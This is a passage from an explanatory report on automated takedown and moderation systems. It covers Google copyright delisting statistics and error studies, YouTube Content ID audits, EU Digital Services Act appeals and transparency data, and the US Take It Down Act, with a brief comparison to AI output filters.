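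The 3% in the last row includes only the problems that Google noticed, so it is not an error rate. TorrentFreak considers Google good at catching mistakes about sites with "a certain audience and reputation", but a little-known blog can't expect the same treatment as WhiteHouse.gov. Senders had reported that site 27 times by late 2024, and Google removed nothing, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Asked to Remove 10 Billion “Pirate” Search Results*.

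### A few companies send most of the notices

Link-Busters, an enforcement company, reported 3.2 billion URLs in 2025, nearly two-thirds of the total. Rivendell reported about 420 million, and MG Premium, which acts for Pornhub's parent company Aylo, reported 390 million. About 600,000 copyright owners had used the system by late 2024, but ten of them accounted for 40% of all links ever reported.

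Accuracy therefore depends heavily on a handful of companies. TorrentFreak attributes Link-Busters' good record to its focus on a limited set of sites, mostly shadow libraries. A fault in Link-Busters' software could still affect millions of links before anyone noticed.

Google may limit how much one sender can report, though it won't confirm this. RightsTech's *Google’s Top DMCA Sender Plateaus at 70 Million Takedowns Per Week* (2026) quotes Google as saying that trusted parties "can submit the quantity they need". But Link-Busters reported almost exactly 10 million URLs a day for most of the second half of September 2026, which suggests a limit. On 5 October it reported 553. Its volume later recovered somewhat, and nobody outside the companies seems to know what happened.

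These figures come from Van der Sar's analysis of Google's data up to 28 November 2026, *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*. By then senders had reported 21.3 billion URLs in total, up from about 19 billion at the end of June. Aylo had become the largest sender, with 130 million URLs in November, most of which were not in Google's index. The share of all reported URLs that were not in the index rose from about a quarter in May to 54% in November. Most of that change came from two senders, though someone who saw only the percentages might think Google had changed its policy.

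### How often notices are wrong

Measuring errors requires opening the links. Urban and colleagues started with all 288,675 notices that Lumen, a public archive, had received between May and October 2013. The notices contained more than 108 million requests, 99.8% of which concerned Google's web search. The researchers drew a random sample of 1,826 requests and, with a team of law students, compared the work named in each request with the material at the link, as far as they could.

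In 4.2% of the requests, the material listed plainly did not match the copyrighted work. If the sample is representative, there were about 4.5 million such requests in six months, with a margin of error from 2 million to 7 million. Some of the software apparently matched single words. A notice about the singer Usher listed a film called *The House of Usher*, and one for the HBO series *Girls* listed an episode of *New Girl*. Another, for the talk show *Real Time with Bill Maher*, listed the 280th page of search results for "real estate agent".

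A larger share of requests, 28.4%, raised clear questions about their validity. In 10.6% of all requests, it was hard to tell which material the sender meant, often because the link led to a list of search results. Another 4.6% did not properly identify the copyrighted work. About 7.3% concerned possible fair uses, such as remixes, and 2.3% concerned something other than copyright, such as a trademark.

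These figures don't show how much lawful material disappeared. More than two-thirds of the requests targeted sites for finding or sharing files, where a badly described link may still lead to a pirated copy. One notice for the Paramount film *An Officer and a Gentleman* listed a link to *Anchorman*, which Paramount also made, so the studio probably had a right to complain about that link anyway. A questionable fair use claim might also fail in court.

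But the researchers probably missed many errors. They could not examine the material in 26% of cases, usually because it was gone, and they assumed those requests were valid unless something else suggested otherwise. Google also withheld some of the notices it had rejected from the archive. Google probably did not catch most of the bad requests, since its reported removal rate around that time was 97.5%.

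Some senders did not check whether a site still existed. The enforcement company MarkMonitor/DtecNet sent 57,555 requests about four file-sharing sites that had closed in 2012. These requests did no obvious harm, but a sender that hasn't noticed a site closing probably isn't checking individual pages on other sites very carefully.

Smaller senders made different mistakes. In a separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google's image search, mostly from individuals and small businesses, 70.2% raised serious questions. One European woman had sent more than half of the requests. She was in a dispute about modelling photographs of herself, and most of her requests concerned written comments that she considered defamatory or threatening, a complaint that copyright law does not cover. Without her requests, 36.8% of the sample still raised serious questions.

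Miller sent her notices in 2013, the year before Google opened its European delisting form. She may have used copyright because no other form was likely to get a quick result. If a company offers a fast procedure for one kind of complaint and a slow one or none for another, some people with the second kind will describe it as the first. Google gives other examples, including a woman who claimed her name was copyrightable when she asked it to remove links to court proceedings.

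An earlier study suggests that the problem predates automation. Urban and Quilter (2006) read all 876 notices in the same archive from January 2002 to August 2005, when people still wrote most of them individually. Urban and colleagues recount that 31% of these notices raised serious questions about the copyright claim and nearly 10% failed to meet the statute's requirements. The two studies counted problems differently, so their percentages are only roughly comparable. *Who Watches the Watchmen* (2019) cites an analysis of 320 notices in which 20% of senders made weak claims, and reports that its own results agree.

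People were already sending many doubtful notices when each one took some effort. Automation then multiplied the number of requests by many thousands, and a company could no longer phone the sender to ask what a notice meant, as it might once have done.

### Fake notices against T-shirt sellers

Some senders know that their claims are false. In November 2023 Google sued two residents of Vietnam, alleging that they had used copyright notices to remove rival T-shirt shops from its search results. According to Google's *Complaint* (2023), they had created at least 65 Google accounts and sent fraudulent notices about more than 117,000 URLs. Google suspected that their notices about another half a million URLs were also fraudulent.

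The scheme required little skill, because anyone with a Google account can fill in the copyright form. The sender enters a name and email address, describes a work, lists the URLs to remove, ticks three boxes to confirm the required statements and types their name as a signature. Google asks for a document that verifies the person's identity on its European delisting form, but the complaint mentions no such check for copyright notices.

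The defendants allegedly claimed to represent Amazon, Taylor Swift, the Philadelphia Eagles and others. In one notice they claimed, on behalf of Elon Musk, the rights to a T-shirt that read "Pharmacy Technician". They also used the name of a company, MyFrogtees LLC, whose supposed address in Albuquerque was a family home. The homeowner had apparently never heard of the company.

A human reviewer would probably have questioned a copyright notice sent in Elon Musk's name over a pharmacy T-shirt. But Google told the court that it received requests about more than 600 million URLs a year and often had to rely on what senders stated. The shops had to work out what had happened after they lost their links. A counter-notice might have helped a shop that knew about the removal, since a sender using a false name is unlikely to go to court to keep a link down.

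Google was in a much better position to sue than any of the shops because it could connect the 65 accounts, had lost advertising revenue and had spent money on the investigation. Even so, the case took ten months. The defendants never appeared, so no court tested the evidence against them. In September 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California permanently barred them from sending false notices, creating Google accounts or promoting their websites through Google (*Google LLC v. Nguyen et al*, 2024).

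By that stage Google was not asking for money, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers*. An American order may also be hard to enforce against people in Vietnam who have already used dozens of false identities. The case did not deter others. Montti (2026) reports in *Google's DMCA Crisis Is Disrupting The Web. It Will Only Get Worse* that people are still using notices to remove legitimate pages.

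Checking identities would stop some of this fraud. It would also slow down photographers and small publishers with genuine complaints, but Google could limit the check to new accounts that report many URLs. Emailing the website and waiting briefly before delisting a page would also help, at least where the site has an obvious contact address.

### The Lumen archive

Outsiders can study copyright notices largely because of Lumen, a project at Harvard's Berkman Center originally called Chilling Effects. It started archiving notices about Google's web search in 2002, and by August 2015 it held more than three million notices listing about 900 million URLs. Google sends Lumen copies of qualifying notices. When Google removes a result, it also links to the notice if the law allows, so users can see who complained.

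Discovering that a notice about the singer Usher had listed *The House of Usher* required the name of the work, the exact URL and the identity of the sender, which a company's own totals don't include. Researchers can also use the Lumen archive to follow one sender across thousands of notices, and website owners can use it to find the complaint that led to a link's removal. Lumen does not cover European privacy delistings, and no comparable archive exists for them.

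Lumen has large gaps because companies choose whether to contribute. Google had received 99.4% of the notices that Urban and colleagues collected, but it did not contribute notices about YouTube, where automatic matching handles many copyright claims. The archive is therefore good evidence about Google Search but poor evidence about the rest of the internet. Urban and colleagues want the law to require senders to submit notices and counter-notices to a central archive.

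The main objection to Lumen is that it republishes the links. A notice about a pirated film contains the addresses of pirated copies, and Google's results page may lead users straight to that notice. One enforcement organisation asked Google to remove search results that linked to a client's own removal requests, but Google refused.

For films and books, the objection has limited force, because the pages were already public, many of the links soon stop working, and someone who wants a pirated film has easier ways to find one. It is much stronger when a notice points to an intimate photograph or a home address, because a public list could then cause the harm that the removal was supposed to prevent. Lumen now hides the full URLs from casual visitors but lets researchers see them, which addresses most of the concern. Hiding them from everyone would prevent anyone from comparing a notice with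 the page it removed.

Access to Google's statistics also depends on Google continuing to publish them. Its public copyright report stopped updating in early May 2026 and still showed 17.9 billion URLs in December. The report had also stopped updating for about five months in 2025, and Google explained neither interruption. The more recent numbers were available only in a 16-gigabyte file, so Van der Sar had to download it and do the count.

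## Automatic copyright matching on YouTube

In 2007 the media company Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion over copyright infringement, and record labels threatened to do the same. Section 512 only required YouTube to respond to notices, but that year it went further and launched Content ID, which compares uploads with recordings that copyright owners have supplied and acts on matches automatically. Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. They made up 99.5% of all copyright actions on YouTube.

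### From reference file to claim

To protect a new song, a record label first gives YouTube a reference file, a copy of the recording that the public never sees. YouTube turns it into a fingerprint, a compact digital description of how the recording sounds, and looks for a match in uploaded videos. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of matching, based on a patent by Google employees. The software first looks for the same recording. If it finds none, it compares melodies, which can catch a cover version. One video can attract several claims, such as from the label that owns the recording and the publisher that owns the tune.

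The label has already told YouTube which countries it holds the rights in and what to do about a match. It can block the video, track how many people watch it, or monetise it by running advertisements and collecting the revenue. Rights holders monetised more than 90% of claims in 2025, and by the end of 2024 Content ID had paid them more than $12 billion. Grosse Ruse-Khan notes in *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online* that most debate about such systems has nevertheless been about blocking. Whatever the rights holder chooses, YouTube blocks any one-to-three-minute Short that has an active claim, according to its *Learn about Content ID claims*.

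The uploader gets a warning before the video is public and can cut out the song or dispute the claim. Some rights holders can also make claims by hand when the software misses something, but YouTube reports that 99.6% of claims in the second half of 2023 were automatic.

### The claimant answers the first dispute

An uploader who disagrees with a claim can go through up to four steps:

1. **Dispute.** The claimant has 30 days to release the claim or reinstate it. If the claimant doesn't respond, the claim expires.
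2. **Appeal.** If the claimant reinstates the claim, the uploader can appeal. The claimant then has seven days to give up the claim or send YouTube a formal removal request.
3. **Removal.** If the request is valid, YouTube takes the video down and gives the channel a copyright strike. Repeated strikes can cost the uploader the whole channel.
4. **Counter-notice.** The uploader can ask for the video back under section 512.

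An uploader whose video is blocked may be able to skip the first step. YouTube holds the advertising revenue during a dispute and then pays it to the winner.

The claimant therefore judges the first two rounds of a dispute about its own claim. YouTube says it cannot determine who owns a work because it is not a court. But it screens counter-notices, and in the second half of 2023 it forwarded only 21% of them to claimants. Some of the rest had no chance of succeeding, such as those from people who thought crediting the owner was enough to allow them to use the work.

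In October 2026 the musician Samantha Shokin found that YouTube had removed her own recording of "Bre Petrunko", a Bulgarian folk song in the public domain, after a removal request from a company, Media Nov Records. YouTube refused both of her counter-notices, the second because it was "unclear" whether she had a valid reason. It told her to contact the company, which did not answer her emails (Gault (2026), in *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell*). A day after Gault's story appeared, IBTimes UK's *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels Gets a Real Musician's Original* (2026) reported that the claim had been withdrawn. Most people with a similar complaint can't expect press coverage.

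### Why a low dispute rate is not a low error rate

Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 Content ID claims in 2025, or 0.51% of the total, and won 67.4% of those disputes. Their successful disputes removed about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35% of the total.

It is tempting to conclude that more than 99% of claims were correct. But suppose that w is the share of all claims that are wrong, and d is the share of wrong claims that uploaders dispute successfully. Then

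w × d = 0.35%, so w = 0.35% / d.

YouTube's figures give the 0.35%, but nobody knows d, and the error rate depends heavily on it:

| Wrong claims that uploaders dispute successfully (d) | Wrong claims as a share of all claims (w) | Wrong claims in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.35% | 9 million |
| 50% | 0.7% | 17 million |
| 10% | 3.5% | 87 million |
| 5% | 6.9% | 173 million |

The value of d is probably well below 100%. Someone who posts a wedding video and earns nothing from it loses little if a record label runs advertisements on it. They may not read the email about the claim, or may assume that the label is right. Uploaders who do care can often clear the claim without a dispute by cutting out the music. Since November 2026, those outside the European Economic Area have also been able to replace a claimed song with an AI-generated instrumental (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube gives creators 4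 AI tracks to clear music copyright claims*). An uploader who had the right to use the original song may find this easier than disputing the claim, which then counts as undisputed.

Uploaders may also fear a strike. Very few disputes end in one, but many uploaders give up after losing a dispute. In the second half of 2023, they lost 1.4 million disputes and appealed only 6% of them. Uploaders won 54% of all appeals in that period, including appeals made without an initial dispute, and 75% in 2025. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so those who gave up would have won less often, but some surely would have won. Of the 82,000 appeals that failed in the second half of 2023, only about 13,500 led to a removal. In the rest, the uploader cancelled the appeal or deleted the video.

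The calculation treats every successful dispute as proof of a wrong claim, but some succeed only because the claimant misses the deadline or decides that a small video isn't worth the effort. In a study of 29 disputed claims that Arnórsson and colleagues cite, rights holders agreed to release eight, and the other 21 expired. Some disputes also fail even though the claim was wrong, because the claimant decides whether to reject them.

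Keller (2021), in *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, took the first published figures as evidence that overblocking is real. That is right in the sense that the system makes many mistakes, although most of them probably divert money and leave the video online. YouTube's figures are more useful for comparing automatic claims with manual ones. In the second half of 2023, uploaders disputed 0.42% of automatic claims and 0.97% of manual ones, which suggests that the software makes mistakes no more often than people who file claims manually.

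### What happened when researchers uploaded music they knew was free

Arnórsson and colleagues measured errors without relying on disputes. They uploaded thousands of blank-screen videos with music whose legal status they had checked, kept the videos private, and recorded which ones Content ID claimed. One set contained 790 classical recordings by performers including the pianist Kimiko Ishizaka. The compositions were in the public domain, and the recordings had Creative Commons licences that YouTube's rules exclude from Content ID. Content ID should have claimed none of them, but it claimed 359, or 45.4%.

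The 45% is the share of free classical recordings that Content ID wrongly claimed, not the share of all its claims that are wrong. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 uploads with music contain free classical recordings and the rest contain protected commercial ones. Content ID claimed about 55% of a second set of 4,000 protected recordings. At these rates, it would correctly claim about 536 of the commercial uploads and wrongly claim nine of the classical ones, so fewer than 2% of the claimed videos would be mistakes. An amateur pianist who uploads free recordings would still face a wrong claim nearly half the time, which a single error rate for the whole system would not show.

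When Content ID claimed a protected recording, it identified the right work 97.9% of the time. In the classical set, it usually identified the composition too, but matched the performance to someone else's. For example, it might match a 1960s performance of a Bach suite to a 2010 recording by another artist. Two pianists playing the same notes sound much alike, but each has rights only in their own recording.

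Other errors came from information that rights holders had entered. One group was named in 19% of the claims on the classical set, and some of these claims attributed a piece by Haydn, who died in 1809, to Bartók, who died in 1945. YouTube does not ask rights holders when a copyright expires, and it relies on them to say where they hold rights. Some compositions, such as Shostakovich's first symphony, are still protected in the EU but not in the US, and 49% of the claims on these compositions wrongly covered the US.

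Asking for expiry dates would be an easy improvement, but it wouldn't stop someone who names the wrong composer, so YouTube would also have to check at least some entries.

### Few companies can use Content ID

Only 7,626 rights holders had access to Content ID in 2025, and 4,454 used it. Applicants must own exclusive rights to a substantial body of material that people frequently upload. Everyone else can request removals through a web form. The Copyright Match Tool is also available to owners who have used the form successfully and to channels in YouTube's revenue-sharing programme. It finds likely copies and lets the owner decide what to do about them.

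YouTube restricts access to Content ID because one bad reference file can affect thousands of videos. In one case, a news channel included NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover in its reference material. Content ID then made claims against other channels that used the footage, including NASA's own. Rights holders are supposed to exclude such segments, according to YouTube's *Best practices for references*. YouTube also looks for suspicious files and queries their owners. If an owner doesn't respond, YouTube removes the file, which releases every claim based on it.

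The figures for the second half of 2023 show how the tools differ:

| Tool | Active users | Claims or removal requests | Rejected as abusive | Challenged by uploaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web form | 169,424 | 1.5 million | 6.2% | 7.5% |
| Copyright Match Tool | 98,503 | 2.2 million | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Web form for large companies | 2,064 | 3.4 million | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Content ID | 4,511 | 1,016 million | Not published | 0.4% |

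In 2025, YouTube's reviewers judged that more than 6% of removal requests made through the open form were probably false claims of ownership, and uploaders challenged 9.9% of the resulting removals. People have impersonated celebrities, backdated their own work and tried to remove rivals' videos.

Vetting clearly helps against this kind of fraud. The table doesn't show that Content ID is nearly twenty times as accurate as the open form, though. A removal takes the whole video down and brings a strike, so uploaders have much more reason to challenge a removal than a claim on their advertising revenue. YouTube's reviewers also don't assess each Content ID claim, so there is no rejection rate to compare. Because Content ID acts far more often, even a small error rate can produce more mistakes than the open form. In 2025, uploaders won more disputes against Content ID than the form received requests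 in the second half of 2023.

Limited access also leaves many owners with weaker protection. In the audit, Content ID claimed about 94% of recordings from the three major labels and 57% of those from independent labels. Some independents may not have wanted to take part, and others can join only through a company that charges a fee. Arnórsson and colleagues suggest giving more owners the matching reports but letting only those who pass stricter checks block or monetise videos. This seems like a good compromise, because a mistaken report does no harm until someone acts on it.

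### What a fingerprint cannot judge

A fingerprint can show that a video contains 20 seconds of a song, but whether the use is legal often depends on why those seconds are there. *YouTube's Private Little Law*, in The Wilson Quarterly, points out that Content ID can't tell whether a snippet comes from a pirated upload or from a music critic discussing an album. American courts consider four factors in fair use cases, and a match mostly provides evidence about one of them, how much of the original work the person used. The other three are the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, and the effect on its market.

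Parody is difficult too, because a good parody has to resemble its target. Ownership is also hard to judge, because a licence or a sale doesn't change the sound. A song has the same fingerprint whether the uploader paid for it or copied it.

More sensitive matching would make some of these problems worse. People try to evade Content ID by changing a song's pitch or mirroring the picture. If YouTube makes matching more sensitive to catch these altered copies, it will also catch more works that are only similar, such as another pianist's recording of the same sonata.

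People can also complain to YouTube about AI-generated imitations of their face or voice, and the resulting likeness claim can block a video completely. In August 2026 YouTube announced four grounds for disputing such claims, including consent and "Parody, Satire, or Public Interest" (Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*). In the announcement, YouTube did not say whether a person would review every dispute.

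### The closest older relative of an output filter

Like Content ID, an output filter on an AI model compares new material with material the operator wants to block and acts without a human decision. Both can act before publication, whereas delisting and ordinary takedowns usually follow a complaint. In the second half of 2023, YouTube stopped more than four million uploads that copied videos it had already removed. A filter for song lyrics or books would have the same trouble with quotation as Content ID and would also need accurate information about who owns each work.

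YouTube's uploaders can see who made a claim and which work it concerns, but a chatbot's users may not know that a filter affected an answer. A developer could therefore receive almost no complaints about a filter that was often wrong. YouTube can also leave a video up and pay the rights holder, while a filter that only blocks answers allows no such compromise.

Developers could borrow the audit's method by asking a model for passages known to be free to use and counting how many the filter blocks. Outside researchers would find this harder than Arnórsson and colleagues did, because YouTube displays each claim, while a chatbot's refusal could come from the filter or from the model's training. They would need the developer to label the refusals that came from the filter.

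## Platform moderation: reasons, appeals and deadlines

Apart from copyright claims, most removals on social media enforce the platforms' own rules on matters such as nudity, hate speech and scams. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) mostly leaves those rules alone and regulates what platforms must tell the people affected and how those people can appeal. It has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024. By contrast, the Take It Down Act, which the US adopted in 2025, gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image published without consent and gives the person who posted it no appeal.

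### What a platform owes its users under the DSA

In December 2025 a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes challenged Facebook's removal of a picture. The photographer had blurred both nipples, in line with the rules of Facebook's owner, Meta.

Under the DSA, Facebook must give the photographer a statement of reasons explaining what it restricted, the facts it relied on, the law or rule it applied, why the picture broke that rule, whether software played a part, and how to appeal. The photographer then has at least six months to complain to Facebook for free, and Facebook can't leave the decision on that complaint to software alone. The photographer can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, with or without complaining to Facebook first. Facebook must cooperate with that body in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decision. The photographer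 can go to court at any point.

People who report a post can use the same appeal steps if the platform leaves it up. The DSA therefore gives both sides an appeal, while European delisting and section 512 each give one to only one side.

It also lets national regulators name organisations with expertise in illegal content as trusted flaggers. Platforms must deal with their notices first, though the platforms still make the decision. Trusted flaggers have had little effect on the overall volume of removals, and most social media moderation starts with the platforms' own software and staff. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) gives figures from the eight largest social platforms for the second half of 2025. The platforms took about 3,500 actions on trusted flaggers' notices, about 1.15 million on legal notices from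 others and nearly 800 million on their own initiative.

A platform must also temporarily stop processing notices from anyone who frequently sends manifestly unfounded ones, after warning them. It must consider how many bad notices the person sent, what share of their notices these were, how much harm they did and what the person intended. This should be much more practical than the American penalty for false copyright notices, because the victim doesn't have to find the sender and sue. But it would do little against people with many accounts, such as the pair Google sued over the T-shirt shops, who had 65.

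The DSA now applies to one chatbot, ChatGPT, which the European Commission added to its list of very large online search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The designation requires OpenAI to assess risks and publish reports. The DSA also requires hosts to give reasons to users whose material they restrict, so this duty doesn't appear to cover a chatbot that declines to answer a question.

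### Appeals to the platform itself

Users had appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' internal systems by February 2026, and the platforms had reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Courts could not have handled that many appeals.

The 30% isn't an error rate, for the same reason that YouTube's dispute figures aren't. It is also hard to say whether a high figure is good or bad. A platform that removes posts carelessly and restores them on request will reverse many decisions, but so will one whose reviewers are unusually willing to admit mistakes. A platform could also lower the figure by rejecting more appeals.

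Outside review is a check on this, but on a much smaller scale. In the first half of 2025, the dispute bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed.

### Winning on the merits and winning by default

The photographer had gone to Appeals Centre Europe, an Irish dispute body that covers six social platforms and reviews whether they applied their own rules correctly. The Centre first requests the disputed content from the platform. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the Centre can rule in the user's favor by default, usually without having seen the content.

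Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). About 12,400 were eligible, and the centre made 10,285 decisions. Users won 9,092 (88%), but 7,378 of those wins were default decisions, made without reviewing the content. In the 2,907 cases where staff did review the content, they overturned the platform's decision 1,714 times (59%) and upheld it 1,193 times.

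The results also depend on what the user wanted:

| What the user disputed | Decisions after review | Platform overturned | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of their own content | nearly 600 | 52% | about 1,200 |
| Refusal to remove content they had reported | about 2,160 | 63% | about 1,100 |
| Suspension of their account | fewer than 150 | 35% | roughly 5,000 |

So in almost four-fifths of its reversals on the merits, the centre told a platform that it should have removed something. An appeal system open to both sides can increase the total amount of material removed, although people often discuss appeals as a protection against over-removal.

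Three civil society groups that monitor hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases and won 68% of them. These groups know the rules and presumably send in the clearest examples they find, so the 63% doesn't mean that platforms wrongly leave up most of what people report.

The process works worst for account suspensions. Meta sent content to the centre in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. Platforms sometimes told the centre that they couldn't find the post that had led to the ban. A default decision should embarrass a platform that can't explain a ban, but it gives the user little to argue with and doesn't restore the account.

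Another body, the Berlin-based User Rights, has a similar split. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases, but in 72.1% of those where it assessed the substance. These figures come from *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, which also reports that two-thirds of User Rights' decisions on restricted content rested on missing information, in cases where the platform should have supplied the content. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in making the system look useful, but that interest does not easily explain the differences they report between platforms. Content ended up where User Rights thought it should in nearly 90% of TikTok cases and around 13% of Meta cases. Users got what they asked for in 69% of TikTok cases, 53% of LinkedIn cases and less than 7% of Meta cases.

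Meta restored the Czech photograph in March 2026, about three months after the photographer complained to the centre. Many other decisions had no effect. After a Champions League match between Liverpool and Galatasaray that month, a non-profit reported hundreds of racist Instagram posts, many of them comparing Black players to monkeys. The centre reviewed 20 and told Meta to remove them all, but several stayed up. The centre takes an average of 65 days to decide a dispute, and by then most of the audience for a post about a football match has gone.

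The dispute over who should pay is less visible but may matter more in the long run. The eleven certified bodies charge users nothing, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, argue that this rewards bodies for handling more cases. The idea behind the system came partly from a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, in which outside review made platforms' decisions more accurate. But complainants in that experiment paid a fee, refunded only if they won, and the decisions bound the platform. The final law made decisions non-binding and a small user fee optional. Since users choose the body, one that charges will lose cases to one that doesn't. Hungary's body charged about €10 until its regulator cut the fee to zero in March 2026.

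Sullivan and colleagues have a point, though they write from experience with an industry group that convenes the platforms, and the platforms would save money if fewer people complained. About half of the disputes that reached Appeals Centre Europe and User Rights were inadmissible, and a refundable €5 fee would probably discourage some of them. But it would also discourage someone who had lost a holiday photo and had never heard of these bodies. Many inadmissible cases came from confusion about what the bodies cover, which clearer information from the platforms could fix without a fee.

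The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, prepared externally for the European Commission and published in November 2026, concluded that the mechanism is working and still developing. It found problems in five areas: which platform decisions qualify, how platforms share case information, how they tell users about the dispute settlement bodies, fees, and whether platforms carry out the bodies' decisions.

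### A database of billions of decisions

Platforms must also send a copy of each statement of reasons, without personal data, to the Commission's public database. The database listed more than 4.7 billion statements on 16 November 2026, according to *Record Sufficiency* (2026).

The database doesn't include the posts or links to them. Researchers can count how often TikTok removed videos for hate speech, but they can't look at a video and judge whether TikTok was right. Lumen's much smaller archive of copyright notices allows that check. Privacy is a good reason to leave the posts out, since many belong to private individuals. But without them, the database mostly shows what platforms report doing, and the platforms' reports are inconsistent with each other.

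Trujillo and colleagues compared 630 million statements from the second half of 2025 with the summary reports that the same eight platforms published for the same months. From July 2025 the Commission had required standard templates, partly so that people could make this comparison. Actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules should appear in both places:

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
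|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

The law requires platforms to submit statements "without undue delay". LinkedIn and Snapchat usually did so on the same day, while X's median delay was 31 days and TikTok's nearly 18. X labelled nearly all its decisions as manual even though it often acted almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked no statements as fully automated.

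YouTube reported that its automated moderation of users' content was 98.9% accurate but had a recall of 0.0015, which would mean that it caught about one in 700 of the items that broke the rules. Both figures can be true because most uploads break no rule, so software that never took any action would be right about nearly all of them. The accuracy figure alone would mislead a reader about how much rule-breaking content the software catches.

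Many of these problems are old. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), a study of the database's first 100 days, found that most platforms left out optional details and that much of the data contradicted the platforms' own reports. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.58 billion statements from the months around the 2024 European elections and found the same kinds of problems a year after launch. It also found no meaningful change in moderation around the vote, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the platforms had changed nothing or the database was too coarse to show what they changed.

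The statements are often empty. *Record Sufficiency* grades 25 of them, one from each of 25 platforms, using a language model whose grades the author checked. In 18, no text explained why the item fell under the rule. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the compulsory field for the facts. Another explained that its team didn't know the date of the content and had entered the decision date instead so that the form would upload. The best of the 25 named two permissions that a browser extension requested but didn't use, so the developer could tell what to fix.

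None of the 25 statements included a way to appeal, but the database has no field for one, and the platform should give the user that information in its direct notice. Twenty-five statements are also far too few to estimate a rate for billions. The examples do show that platforms fill in a compulsory field, and that a platform handling millions of decisions a day will do so with as little effort as the form allows.

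### Forty-eight hours

The Take It Down Act covers nude or sexual images of identifiable people published without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Its criminal ban on knowingly publishing them took effect when the president signed the law on 19 May 2025, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains. Platforms had another year to set up a removal process.

The process applies to websites, apps and other services that give users a place to post. A request needs four things, which Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, the company's own request form, lists:

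1. A physical or electronic signature.
2. Enough information to find the image.
3. A short statement, in good faith, that the person didn't consent to publication.
4. Contact details.

This request resembles a copyright notice, except that the person making it doesn't need to own the copyright. Before the Act, people who wanted an intimate picture removed quickly often used copyright, which works for a selfie but not for a photograph taken by an ex-partner, because the photographer normally owns the rights. The new request also omits the only part of a copyright notice that is made under penalty of perjury.

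Once a platform has a valid request, it must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows about. Platforms typically find copies by computing a hash, a short string of characters derived from the file, and searching for other files with the same one. A simple hash changes completely if someone crops the picture or saves it at a lower quality. Software that tolerates small changes can catch these altered versions, but it will sometimes match a different picture, just as Content ID sometimes mistakes one pianist's recording for another's. The Act requires only the search for identical copies, so a persistent abuser can keep posting altered versions and force the victim to file a new request for each one.

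The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces these duties. Platforms that don't comply risk a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). Before the deadline, the FTC wrote to platforms asking them to accept requests from people without accounts and to let people track each request, the National Law Review reports. When enforcement began in May 2026, the FTC opened a complaint website and sent warning letters to a dozen sites. In September, its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) advised victims to report any platform that hadn't acted after 48 hours.

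These steps all concern platforms that do too little. The Act has no counter-notice process, doesn't require the platform to tell the person who posted the image, and sets no penalty for a false request. It protects platforms from lawsuits over good-faith removals, even if the image turns out to be lawful. It also doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they received or refused, so the FTC will hear from people whose requests failed, but probably from almost nobody whose lawful image was removed.

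### Whether speed is worth the mistakes

The argument for a short deadline is that the harm comes early and is hard to reverse. Other people can save an intimate image within minutes and post it elsewhere, and each copy then needs its own request. Removal also can't make a victim's colleagues forget what they saw. If a platform took 65 days, like Appeals Centre Europe, or even a week, most of the damage would already be done. A mistaken removal usually does much less harm, because someone who loses a consensual picture for a week can put it back.

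A fixed number of hours is also more practical than a duty to act "promptly", because victims and the FTC can both tell whether 48 hours have passed without arguing each time about what counts as prompt.

The argument against begins with the platform's incentives. Suppose that a request has probability p of being valid, that the FTC would penalise one in a hundred wrongful refusals at $53,088 each, and that hosting the picture is worth $1 to the platform. Refusing then has an expected cost of p × 1% × $53,088, or about $531 × p, so the platform saves money by removing the picture whenever p is above roughly 0.2%. The 1% penalty rate and the $1 value are invented, but the conclusion holds even if both change a lot. If the FTC penalised only one in ten thousand wrongful refusals, removal would still be cheaper for any request with at least a 19% chance of being valid.

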